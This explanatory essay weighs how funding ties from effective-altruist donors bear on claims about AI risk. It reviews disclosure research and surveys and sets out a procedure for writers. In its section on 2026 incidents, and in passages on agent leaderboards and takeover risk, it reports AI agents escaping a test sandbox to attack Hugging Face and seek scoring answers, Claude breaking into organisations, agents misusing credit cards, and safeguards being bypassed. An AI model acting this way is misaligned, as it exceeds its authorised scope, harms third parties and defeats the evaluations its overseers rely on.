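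Students generally underestimated the jars, which complicates the result because inflated advice could be closer to the truth by accident. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people worked with the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses and had much better information. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose their incentive and $255,394 when they did. As in the first experiment, the people they advised earned less after disclosure (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

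Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which some advisers gained if people picked the worse of two lotteries. Of those who got the bad advice, 52 percent followed it when the adviser didn't disclose the incentive, and 81 percent when the adviser did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing it because a refusal might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Someone reading an AI safety report at home should feel little of this pressure, but a congressional aide advised by a colleague might feel more.

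In other experiments, disclosure did reduce bias when people got feedback on the advice or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that most doctors with a conflict believe their own advice, so a patient has no lie to detect. The same objection applies to forecasts about advanced AI, because it may take many years to find out who was right.

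Doctors sometimes trust a study less because of who funded it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied each trial's rigour and whether its summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the US government's medical research agency, or no one as the funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding, and the doctors discounted rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones.

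An editorial in NEJM, which published the trial, objected to this and urged doctors to believe the data. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives a better answer. Readers can't see withheld data or unpublished failures. If these are more common in industry research, it is rational to discount even a trial that looks excellent, though nobody knows by how much.

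Other doctors barely reacted to funding disclosures. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. On a ten-point scale, the psychiatrists rated its credibility 4.64 on average when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when asked directly, they strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results, which suggests that people can know about funding bias in general and still fail to consider it when judging a particular study. A trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect either.

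### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies by examining the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 had. That number rose to 32 when they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study or postdoctoral work.

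These percentages leave out many professors who didn't publish enough information, and four elite departments don't represent all of academia. The counts also don't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intended to influence research, because no lawsuit has forced the companies to release internal documents, as happened with tobacco companies. They also acknowledge that critical researchers often need access that only the companies can give, a problem METR shares.

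More recent studies cover far more papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on how computers process language, many more than the first study's funding figures would suggest. It draws no conclusion about whether the conflicts did any harm.

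Disclosures can also miss most of the ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that only one in five papers disclosed any link to industry, so a reader relying on disclosures would have thought the other four in five were independent. The researchers then checked the authors, reviewers and editors for ties, and judged that only about one in five papers was likely to have been independent throughout.

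### Who gains from a warning about AI?

A drug trial's results can directly affect the manufacturer's profits. Favourable results help persuade regulators to approve the drug and doctors to prescribe it, and the company earns money on each prescription. Unfavourable results put both approval and sales at risk.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a favourable drug trial is a report that Claude is safe. If AI research followed the pattern in medicine, Anthropic's funding would lead researchers to be too reassuring about its models. That would support the pause campaigners' complaint that funders make advocates too soft on the company, but not the claim that donors manufactured the alarm.

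A warning about AI can enrich Anthropic's shareholders only indirectly. Investors might conclude that a dangerous product must be powerful and pay more for the shares. Customers might choose Anthropic because it seems more careful than its rivals, or governments might pass rules that cost those rivals more. But a warning could also lead governments to delay Anthropic's next model, or put customers off AI altogether. A shareholder such as Moskovitz can't know in advance whether a frightening report will raise or lower the value of his foundation's stake, so the motive is weaker than a drug maker's.

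The tobacco comparison has the same weakness. Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about the harm their product did, while AI safety donors pay people to publicise the harm AI could do. A closer parallel would be a maker of filter cigarettes that paid for research on the dangers of unfiltered ones. The research might be entirely correct, but the company would still hope that smokers switched to its cigarettes instead of quitting.

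AI safety nonprofits have a more direct interest in the risk being serious. If an organisation with a $5 million budget for studying AI catastrophe concluded that catastrophe was very unlikely, its donors might reasonably spend the money on malaria instead, and its staff would lose their jobs whatever happened to Anthropic's share price. Organisations that evaluate AI models also benefit if alarm leads governments to require evaluations. Cancer researchers and climate scientists have a similar interest in their subjects being important, so this incentive isn't enough to dismiss a whole field, but it is a reason to look closely at how an organisation chose its questions and whether it publishes reassuring results.

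### Is a strong belief a conflict of interest?

Many donors to AI safety probably care more about the cause than about their shares. Moskovitz and Tuna funded work on AI years before Anthropic existed. Critics who call effective altruism an ideology worry instead that a strong prior belief can distort research as much as money can.

Researchers disagree about whether to call nonfinancial interests conflicts of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues define the term to include goals such as power and status as well as money. John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski went further in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research* (2018), arguing that nutrition scientists should disclose relevant advocacy and even their own diets. They might say that a committed vegan who studies the health effects of meat has an obvious stake in the answer, even if nobody pays her for it.

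Lisa Bero, who co-wrote both the passive smoking study and the Cochrane review, takes the opposite view. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), she and Quinn Grundy argued that everyone has beliefs and personal experiences, which a researcher can't give up the way she can sell shares or turn down a grant. If opinions counted as conflicts, they warned, financial ties would be harder to notice, and people could use the rule to exclude anyone they disagreed with. They saw including people with different beliefs as a better remedy for strong ones.

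Bero and Grundy's distinction seems right for an individual researcher. Fearing AI is no more a conflict of interest than thinking the fear is silly, and a rule that disqualified researchers for holding one view would also have to disqualify those who hold the other.

The distinction is harder to maintain when a donor who is convinced that AI could kill everyone pays only people who agree, because his grantees then have a financial interest in sharing his belief. A grantee might own no shares and care nothing about Anthropic, but still lose her salary if she changed her mind. Her situation is closer to the pressure to win grants that Nancy Connell described at Johns Hopkins than to having a stake in a company's share price.

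### How someone could measure the effect of EA grants

The figures on drugs, tobacco and technology companies don't measure how effective altruist grants affect conclusions about AI. Researchers could try to measure this with a study modelled on Barnes and Bero's. They would collect reports on AI risk, hide the names of authors and funders, and ask readers to rate how severe a danger each report describes. They would then compare the ratings of reports that had effective altruist funding with the ratings of the rest.

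The number of reports the researchers would need depends on the size of the bias. If half of the independent reports judged the danger severe and the bias was as large as in drug trials, they would need about 200 reports from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would need only a couple of dozen to detect a bias as large as the one in the passive smoking reviews.

A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that grants had changed anyone's mind, because funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. To test whether grants change views, the researchers could track authors' conclusions before and after their first grant or, if funders opened their records, compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out.

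## Do people without these funding ties reach the same conclusions about AI risk?

People without these funding ties share some of the conclusions. They mostly accept that AI agents have broken into computers without being told to. They agree much less about whether AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and the most detailed estimates of that risk come from people or projects close to effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known outsider, was warning of extinction almost three years before a foundation linked to the movement supported him, though he has since taken his shortest timeline from someone in the movement.

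### Setting the funded work aside

A simple but harsh test is to look only at work that effective altruist donors did not fund, since few others have paid for research on catastrophic AI risk. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave the field $400 million in 2025, while Schmidt Sciences, a foundation outside the movement, gave $10 million. Excluding Coefficient's grantees would leave few specialists, even if the money had never changed anyone's mind.

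In the table, "dependent" means donors associated with the movement pay for most of the work. "Partial" means that they pay for some of it, or that people close to them help produce it.

| Source | Tie | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's disclosure of the July 2026 attack | No known tie | The victim reported it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports | Partial | The companies paid for them, but Moskovitz put early money into both |
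| Geoffrey Hinton | None known before January 2026, partial since | Good Ventures supports his advocacy |
| Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero | Partial, perhaps dependent | Several of LawZero's first donors also fund AI safety groups |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Partial | Governments back it, Bengio chairs it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Taxpayers fund it, some senior staff have links to the movement |
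| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | Dependent | Open Philanthropy has been a main funder |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Dependent | Coefficient provides most of its money |
| AAAI's survey of researchers | No known tie | A scientific society ran it |
| Yann LeCun | No known tie | Meta employed him, and he now has his own AI company |
| Gary Marcus | No known tie | He is a retired professor who writes books and a newsletter |
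| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Partial | Staff of AI companies and safety groups helped with their tests of agents |

### Hinton and Bengio

The Logic, a Canadian business publication, has linked headlines about Hinton and Bengio to a coordinated and well-funded campaign to convince people that AI threatens humanity. In Hinton's case, the dates don't fit the idea that the funding came before his warnings. He worked half-time at Google for ten years after it bought his company for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). He told the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that he left Google because he was old, and that he used his departure to warn about "the existential threat" because too many people dismissed it as science fiction.

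Geoffrey Hinton's argument came from his own field. Many copies of one AI model can each be trained on different data and then combine the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy learns what the others have learned, whereas people have to explain things to each other in sentences. Hinton spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains, and Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that one reason he gave for leaving Google was that he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare.

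In January 2026, Good Ventures gave US$700,000 to support Hinton as a "high-profile global ambassador for AI safety", according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The gift can't explain warnings he had been giving since 2023, but he now has a funding tie, and he has judged such ties strictly. In 2025 he said of Google, "You can't take their money and then not be influenced" (Kumar, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, 2025).

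Bengio has a longer connection to this funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for safety research to Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. He became a prominent voice on extinction risk only in 2023, so if the grant changed his views, the effect took about six years to appear.

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) names Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences among its donors. LawZero is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act by itself. This project would be much less valuable if AI agents turned out to be easy to control. LawZero (2025) announced that a Gates Foundation grant that August brought the total to over $35 million. The grant makes LawZero less dependent on effective altruists, but not on technology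 fortunes, since Bill Gates made his at Microsoft.

### Governments and surveys

More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of some 30 countries. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities they would need to escape human control, but that some of those abilities were improving. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. Bengio, who chaired the report, has given stronger warnings in public, which suggests that he didn't simply write his own views into it. The report came out before the incidents of summer 2026.

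The UK's AI Security Institute has public funding and access to unreleased models. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. It has some ties to the movement. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI and, before that, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. In 2024, she, Beth Barnes of METR and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind helped choose the speaker for Hinton's annual lectures on AI safety (Global Risk Institute, 2024).

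The most quoted survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those they contacted. One group estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. Since the second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind.

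The sponsor could influence only the survey's questions, wording and sample. Most respondents had no grant from an effective altruist donor to protect, so rejecting the survey because of its funding would mean ignoring the opinions of many outsiders.

In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human abilities, and about 70 percent opposed halting research on such AI until people could fully control it. These respondents sound less alarmed than those in the AI Impacts survey, but the results don't contradict each other, because these questions weren't about extinction risk. AI has improved so much since both surveys that researchers might answer differently today.

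Some of the lowest estimates of AI risk also come from a source with these funding ties. The Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its money from Coefficient, as The Stanford Review points out. In a tournament the institute's researchers ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent.

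### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack after escaping from a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. The discovery did not depend on funding from AI safety donors, because Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

Even The Stanford Review accepts that the attack happened, though it overstates the scale. It writes that over 1,200 agents colluded to escape, but the investigators found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 joined the attack.

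People outside the network have less evidence about why the agents carried out the attack, because they have to rely on OpenAI or on METR and Redwood Research, two organisations close to the movement. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) repeats the common explanation that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records and thought that most of the attack was an attempt to understand how the test was scored. In either case, the agents were using forbidden means to get a good result, which doesn't require a wish for power over people.

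Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests is also fairly strong evidence, since the company was preparing to go public and had no obvious reason to invent victims. The break-ins took place even if the publicity made its models look powerful.

### What the sceptics say

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that language models learn to predict text without learning how the physical world works, so larger versions won't reach human-level intelligence. He also thinks that a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily try to dominate anyone, because engineers can choose its goals and build in guardrails. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then founded AMI Labs. The company is developing an alternative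 to language models, so he stands to gain if investors share his doubts about them.

Recent progress counts against LeCun's first argument. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano cites a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did under 2 percent of them acceptably a year ago and now do around 40 percent, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). LeCun can reply that doing freelance work is far from general intelligence. The Hugging Face attack counts against his second argument, because those agents had a goal and guardrails and got past the guardrails. He could blame this on building agents from language models. If so, he and Hinton disagree less about present systems than about whether companies will replace them with something safer.

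Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably in situations that differ from their training data. He doubts that language models will become superintelligent, but he thinks AI should be regulated because it is unreliable. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has asked Congress to create an agency to oversee AI. He therefore supports some of the movement's policies while rejecting its forecasts.

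Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, his former doctoral student, made the most developed case against expecting catastrophe from AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. That would leave time to control AI by familiar means such as limited permissions, monitoring and audits. In 2024 they also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They said there are no past extinctions from AI to count, no accepted theory for deriving the risk, and no record of how well forecasters predict comparable events.

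Their own research supports a milder version of the safety advocates' complaint. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20,000 tests of AI agents and searched the records for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked for the test on Hugging Face instead of doing the task, the year before OpenAI's agents attacked that platform. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights. On the project's Princeton University website, the team thanks people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety group Apollo Research. Even the field's leading sceptics therefore work with people in the network they criticise, though being thanked for help doesn't mean those people funded the project.

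### From break-ins to extinction

People without these funding ties have clearly also found that agents sometimes act outside their authorised scope. Hugging Face, two AI companies and two sceptics all reported examples. People without the ties also found that users can get around current safeguards, though the UK institute's links to effective altruism make this second case of independent agreement less certain.

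Getting from there to a probability of extinction takes several more steps, and the best-known attempt to put numbers on them comes from Open Philanthropy itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six claims. By 2070, he asked, will it be feasible to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world (65 percent)? Will there be strong incentives to build it (80 percent)? Will it be much harder to build safely than unsafely (40 percent)? Will some of it seek power in harmful ways (65 percent)? Will that end with humanity losing control (40 percent), and would that be an existential catastrophe (95 percent)? Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so he could multiply them:

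*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. The total depends heavily on judgements that nobody can check yet. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary controls might put the third claim at 10 percent instead of 40, which would give a total of about 1.3 percent. Putting the third and fifth claims at 80 percent each would give about 21 percent. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to raise the fourth probability, but it is weak evidence about the fifth, because OpenAI contained its agents.

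Even people who give high estimates of AI risk admit that little supports them. Fortune reported that Hinton called his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover a "wild guess". Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, but said in November 2026 that any figure was an expression of subjective opinion. Jensen Huang, who made his fortune selling AI chips at Nvidia, dismissed a 10 percent estimate from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but Hinton would probably agree that the number isn't a measurement.

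### Borrowed arguments and shared mistakes

People who take no money from the movement can still get their ideas from it. Hinton used to say that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In November 2026, after hearing Christiano speak, he said that it might happen in the next 18 months and that this was "terrifying". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported that he planned to pass the warning on to government leaders that Friday, and he briefed the EU's heads of government in Dublin that day. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke afterwards of the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI".

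Christiano is about as close to the network as anyone. He used to have ties to METR and Anthropic's trust, and he is married to Ajeya Cotra, a former Coefficient employee who co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation. He also advises the US government on AI standards and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, so his expertise is not in doubt. But if a European minister now says AI could overtake people in 18 months, Christiano, Hinton and the minister are not three independent sources for that estimate.

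Hinton's agreement still adds some support, because he understands neural networks well enough to reject a bad argument about them. It adds more on questions he has worked on himself, such as how digital systems share what they learn, than on questions where he has only heard about the evidence. Some of that evidence isn't public. Christiano said that three METR researchers had spent weeks with Anthropic's private data and reached a conclusion similar to his own about the accelerating pace of AI research, but couldn't publish their results.

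People without these funding ties can also share a mistaken view. When Hinton was a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, almost everyone there told him that neural networks were a waste of time. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that the simplest networks couldn't do certain things, and researchers took this to be true of all networks. For years they also assumed that larger networks would get stuck on poor solutions while learning. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that this seemed so plausible that nobody checked whether it was true.

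## When does a motive count against an argument, and how should a writer report it?

A speaker's motive matters much more when listeners have to take the speaker's word than when they can check the argument themselves. If an AI safety group depends on Anthropic's shareholders for money, readers have reason to give its unsupported warnings less weight, but not to conclude that AI is safe. In October 2026 The Stanford Review accused effective altruists of orchestrating support for an AI slowdown, partly through an open letter by AI company employees. The Review correctly named two funders of a group that helped organise the letter, but misreported who runs those funders and what the employees asked for.

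### Attacking the speaker instead of the claim

Suppose a farmer tells a town meeting that a planned road will flood the fields below it. A neighbour replies that the farmer only says this because the road would cross his land. The reply is a circumstantial ad hominem, an attempt to defeat a claim by pointing to the speaker's situation. The farmer does have an interest in stopping the road, but someone still needs to check the drainage to find out whether the fields would flood.

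Khaleej Times reported that the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and that the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Few readers would mistake either insult for evidence about AI. A true statement about someone's shares is more persuasive because it sounds like evidence and sometimes is evidence.

The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring, but other chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaved. Dismissing fears about AI because they spread through science fiction or an internet forum is the same mistake as rejecting the ring because of the daydream. A belief's origin does matter if it was the belief's only support.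 Someone who expects rain only because a stranger predicted it should stop expecting it if the stranger was joking, though it may still rain.

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for a version of this habit, in which a critic assumes that opponents are wrong and explains how they came to be so silly. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver, then five years old, concluded that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis thought a critic should show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. If someone believes he has a large bank balance, a doubter has to check the sums first, and should ask about wishful thinking only if they are wrong.

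David Sacks has sometimes taken Bulver's shortcut. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. If such a plot existed, it might explain people's fear, but the fear could still be justified. An Economist editorial, published in Spanish by Infobae as *La idea más importante del siglo* (2026), complained that critics found it easier to attack the "nerds" than to address the substance. People who answer Sacks by listing his investments in AI companies are also taking the shortcut.

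### When bias is a fair objection

Lewis's rule works well for triangles and bank balances, which anyone can check. It is less helpful when checking would take years or require secret documents. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books on fallacies, argued that it is often reasonable to bring up a speaker's bias. He set out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. A biased person is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides.
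2. This person is biased.
3. So this person is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides before reaching this conclusion.

An argument about someone's motive can give reason to doubt how they reached a conclusion. A critic who then calls the conclusion false is making a claim that the premises don't support.

Walton also thought that the force of the objection depends on the kind of discussion. People expect a defence lawyer to want her client acquitted, because arguing for one side is her job, but they expect a judge to be impartial, so it matters more if the judge is the client's cousin. Encode AI openly campaigns for AI regulation, so readers already expect it to argue for one side. METR is supposed to weigh the evidence about a company's safety impartially, so a grant from an Anthropic investor is more worrying if it goes to METR than if it goes to Encode AI.

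Critics can also take a fair objection too far. Walton and other philosophers use the term "poisoning the well" for treating a speaker as so biased that nothing he says could count as evidence. A critic who thinks METR's praise of Anthropic is corrupt and its criticism is only for show no longer treats METR's reports as evidence of anything.

### What readers can check for themselves

Anyone can check the estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million by looking up the chip's speed, trying another rental price and redoing the calculation. They could check it the same way if Anthropic's chief lobbyist had made the estimate.

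Testimony is a claim that listeners accept on the speaker's word because they cannot check it. When Paul Christiano said that METR researchers had spent weeks with Anthropic's private data and found that AI research was speeding up, his audience could not see the data. Friendships between METR and Anthropic staff, and METR's need to keep Anthropic's cooperation, are therefore directly relevant to how much the audience should trust the claim.

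Most statements about AI risk combine reasoning that readers can check with judgements they may have to take on trust. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk multiplies six probabilities, and anyone can check the multiplication. But readers who accept his 40 percent for the chance that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI are mostly trusting his judgement, unless his supporting arguments persuade them. His ties to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic are therefore somewhat relevant to the 40 percent, though not to the multiplication.

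How much of a claim counts as testimony also depends on the reader. A graduate student with a free month could go through all of Carlsmith's reasons, but a legislator with forty bills to read before Friday will probably look at the final number and ask who produced it. That's understandable, but she should remember that she has judged the author rather than the argument.

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated AI in a pair of open letters. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the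 word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people.

Alexander co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, so he has a reputation at stake, but readers don't need to know that to judge his reply. For example, they might object that a system can be more intelligent than people and still be easy to control. Alexander also accused Pinker of having thought further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2. This accusation doesn't refute Pinker's argument about intelligence, but it should worry anyone who trusts Pinker's forecasts because of who he is. Alexander addressed the arguments before he attacked Pinker's conduct, the order Lewis recommended.

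### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a non-specialist can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", he suggested looking at five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what people who can judge their expertise think of them, including the bodies that award credentials;
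- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A donor's shareholding falls under only one of these. Goldman thought that track records might be the most useful, because even a beginner can often check whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would. Effective altruists have a good record of predicting rapid AI progress, and the Infobae editorial praised how often they had been right. But being right about how fast AI will improve doesn't make someone right about whether people will lose control of it, and nobody has a track record on extinction.

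Goldman was also wary of judging a claim by how many people agree with it. If a guru has a hundred followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word, because they would have agreed just as readily if he were wrong. Followers who partly depend on him for their views can add evidence, but only if they are more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong.

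### How much is an interested warning worth?

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much an expert's financial interest and repeated warnings matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger from AI is serious. A disinterested expert has an 80 percent chance of warning her if the danger is serious and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. For an expert whose salary depends on public concern, those chances are 95 percent and 76 percent.

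The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a warning is if the danger is serious than if it isn't. It is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for the disinterested expert and 0.95 ÷ 0.76 = 1.25 for the interested one. To update her estimate, the reader multiplies her odds by this ratio:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A warning from the disinterested expert multiplies those odds by 4, which gives 1, or a 50 percent chance. A warning from the interested expert multiplies them by only 1.25, which gives 0.3125, or about a 24 percent chance.

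| Warning comes from | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One disinterested expert | 4 | 50% |
| One interested expert | 1.25 | 24% |
| Five interested experts who judge independently | 3.05 | 43% |
| Five interested experts who repeat one another | 1.25 | 24% |

The interested expert's warning is weak evidence because she would probably have given it anyway. But even if she would have given it whatever the facts, the reader's estimate would stay at the initial 20 percent, not fall below it. **Discounting a warning therefore moves a reader back towards her starting estimate and does not show that the danger is absent.** A critic who thinks the chance is closer to zero needs separate evidence, such as a good argument that ordinary safeguards will work.

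Whether experts reached their views independently can matter more than whether they are biased. If each expert looked at the evidence separately, five weak warnings raise the estimate to 43 percent, and twenty raise it to 96 percent. If all twenty experts got the idea from the same person, the estimate should stay at about 24 percent. Real experts are usually somewhere in between, since they read each other's work but also do some of their own. If a critic shows that ten organisations share a donor and a favourite blog, that is a better reason to count them as fewer than ten independent sources than to ignore them.

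Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real expert, but writing down estimates forces a critic to state his claim, usually that the expert would have warned even if there were nothing to fear. If a writer just mentions a conflict of interest, readers are unlikely to adjust for it well. In experiments on disclosure, people often corrected too little or in the wrong places.

### Chosen evidence and costly admissions

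An expert with a stake in the outcome can also mislead without saying anything false. For example, a lab runs independent tests on an AI model for some dangerous behaviour. Each test has a 40 percent chance of an alarming result if the model is dangerous and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The lab then announces one alarming result to the same reader, who initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

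If that was the lab's only test, the likelihood ratio is 4 and her estimate rises to 50 percent. If the lab ran ten tests and planned to announce one alarming result if it got any, the ratio is only about 1.5, because even a harmless model has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. Her estimate then rises to about 28 percent. If she learns that the other nine tests found nothing, it drops below 3 percent, because a dangerous model would probably have failed more than one test. Checking the announcement would not have helped her, because it was accurate, so she needed to ask about the other nine tests.

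A motive matters a little even when an argument is sound, because it gives readers a reason to ask what the speaker left out. This also applies to speakers who want to reassure readers. A company, for example, could announce the one test its model passed and leave out the tests it failed.

A statement against interest is one that could harm the speaker, so it is harder to explain by motive. American courts admit some second-hand reports of such statements, which would normally be excluded as hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. If the interested expert in the first example said the danger was not serious, the reader's estimate would drop from 20 percent to about 5 percent. The same reassurance from the disinterested expert would lower it only to about 6 percent.

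A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from an employee who would lose money by giving it. If she would speak up with probability 0.4 when the danger was serious and 0.04 when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 10. One warning from her would raise the estimated probability of serious danger from 20 to 71 percent, even though she would stay silent more often than not.

It is hard to tell whether a speaker loses anything by making a statement. An AI company's chief executive who calls for regulation might lose customers, but he might also gain from rules that hurt his rivals more. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a clearer case of loss, since he left without any shares, although he also gained a very large audience. A writer who says that a statement hurt the speaker should name the loss and check whether the speaker got something in return.

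### A procedure for writers

Someone who writes about money and AI safety can turn all this into six steps:

1. Classify the claim. Work out which parts a reader could check and which parts depend on the speaker's word.
2. Document the tie. Give the amount, the date and who decided on the grant, and say if any of these is unknown.
3. Say what the interest predicts, ideally before looking at what the group did. "Tallinn's grantees will go easy on Anthropic" is a prediction. "Tallinn's grantees will have opinions about AI" isn't.
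4. Look for contrary cases, and report them as prominently as the cases that fit.
5. Answer the argument, or tell readers that the article is only about the tie and leaves the argument open.
6. Hold both sides to the same standard.

The size of a grant can greatly change how readers see a funding tie. METR doesn't publish how much it receives from Jaan Tallinn, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations. Its 2026 list includes $775,000 from Tallinn for METR and a further $1,426,000 that it marks separately. The $2.2 million total is about 3 percent of the $71 million in commitments that METR said it had raised in six months. It is true that METR gets money from an Anthropic investor, but readers will form a very different impression if they are also told that the money is a few percent of METR's funding.

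The same list shows $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for PauseAI Global in 2026. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, and this funding is hard to explain if they wanted only to protect the company's value. It counts against the claim that Anthropic's investors won't pay for opposition to Anthropic. It doesn't show that pause campaigners get a fair share of the money, because the total of about $1.5 million is small next to the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to direct that year.

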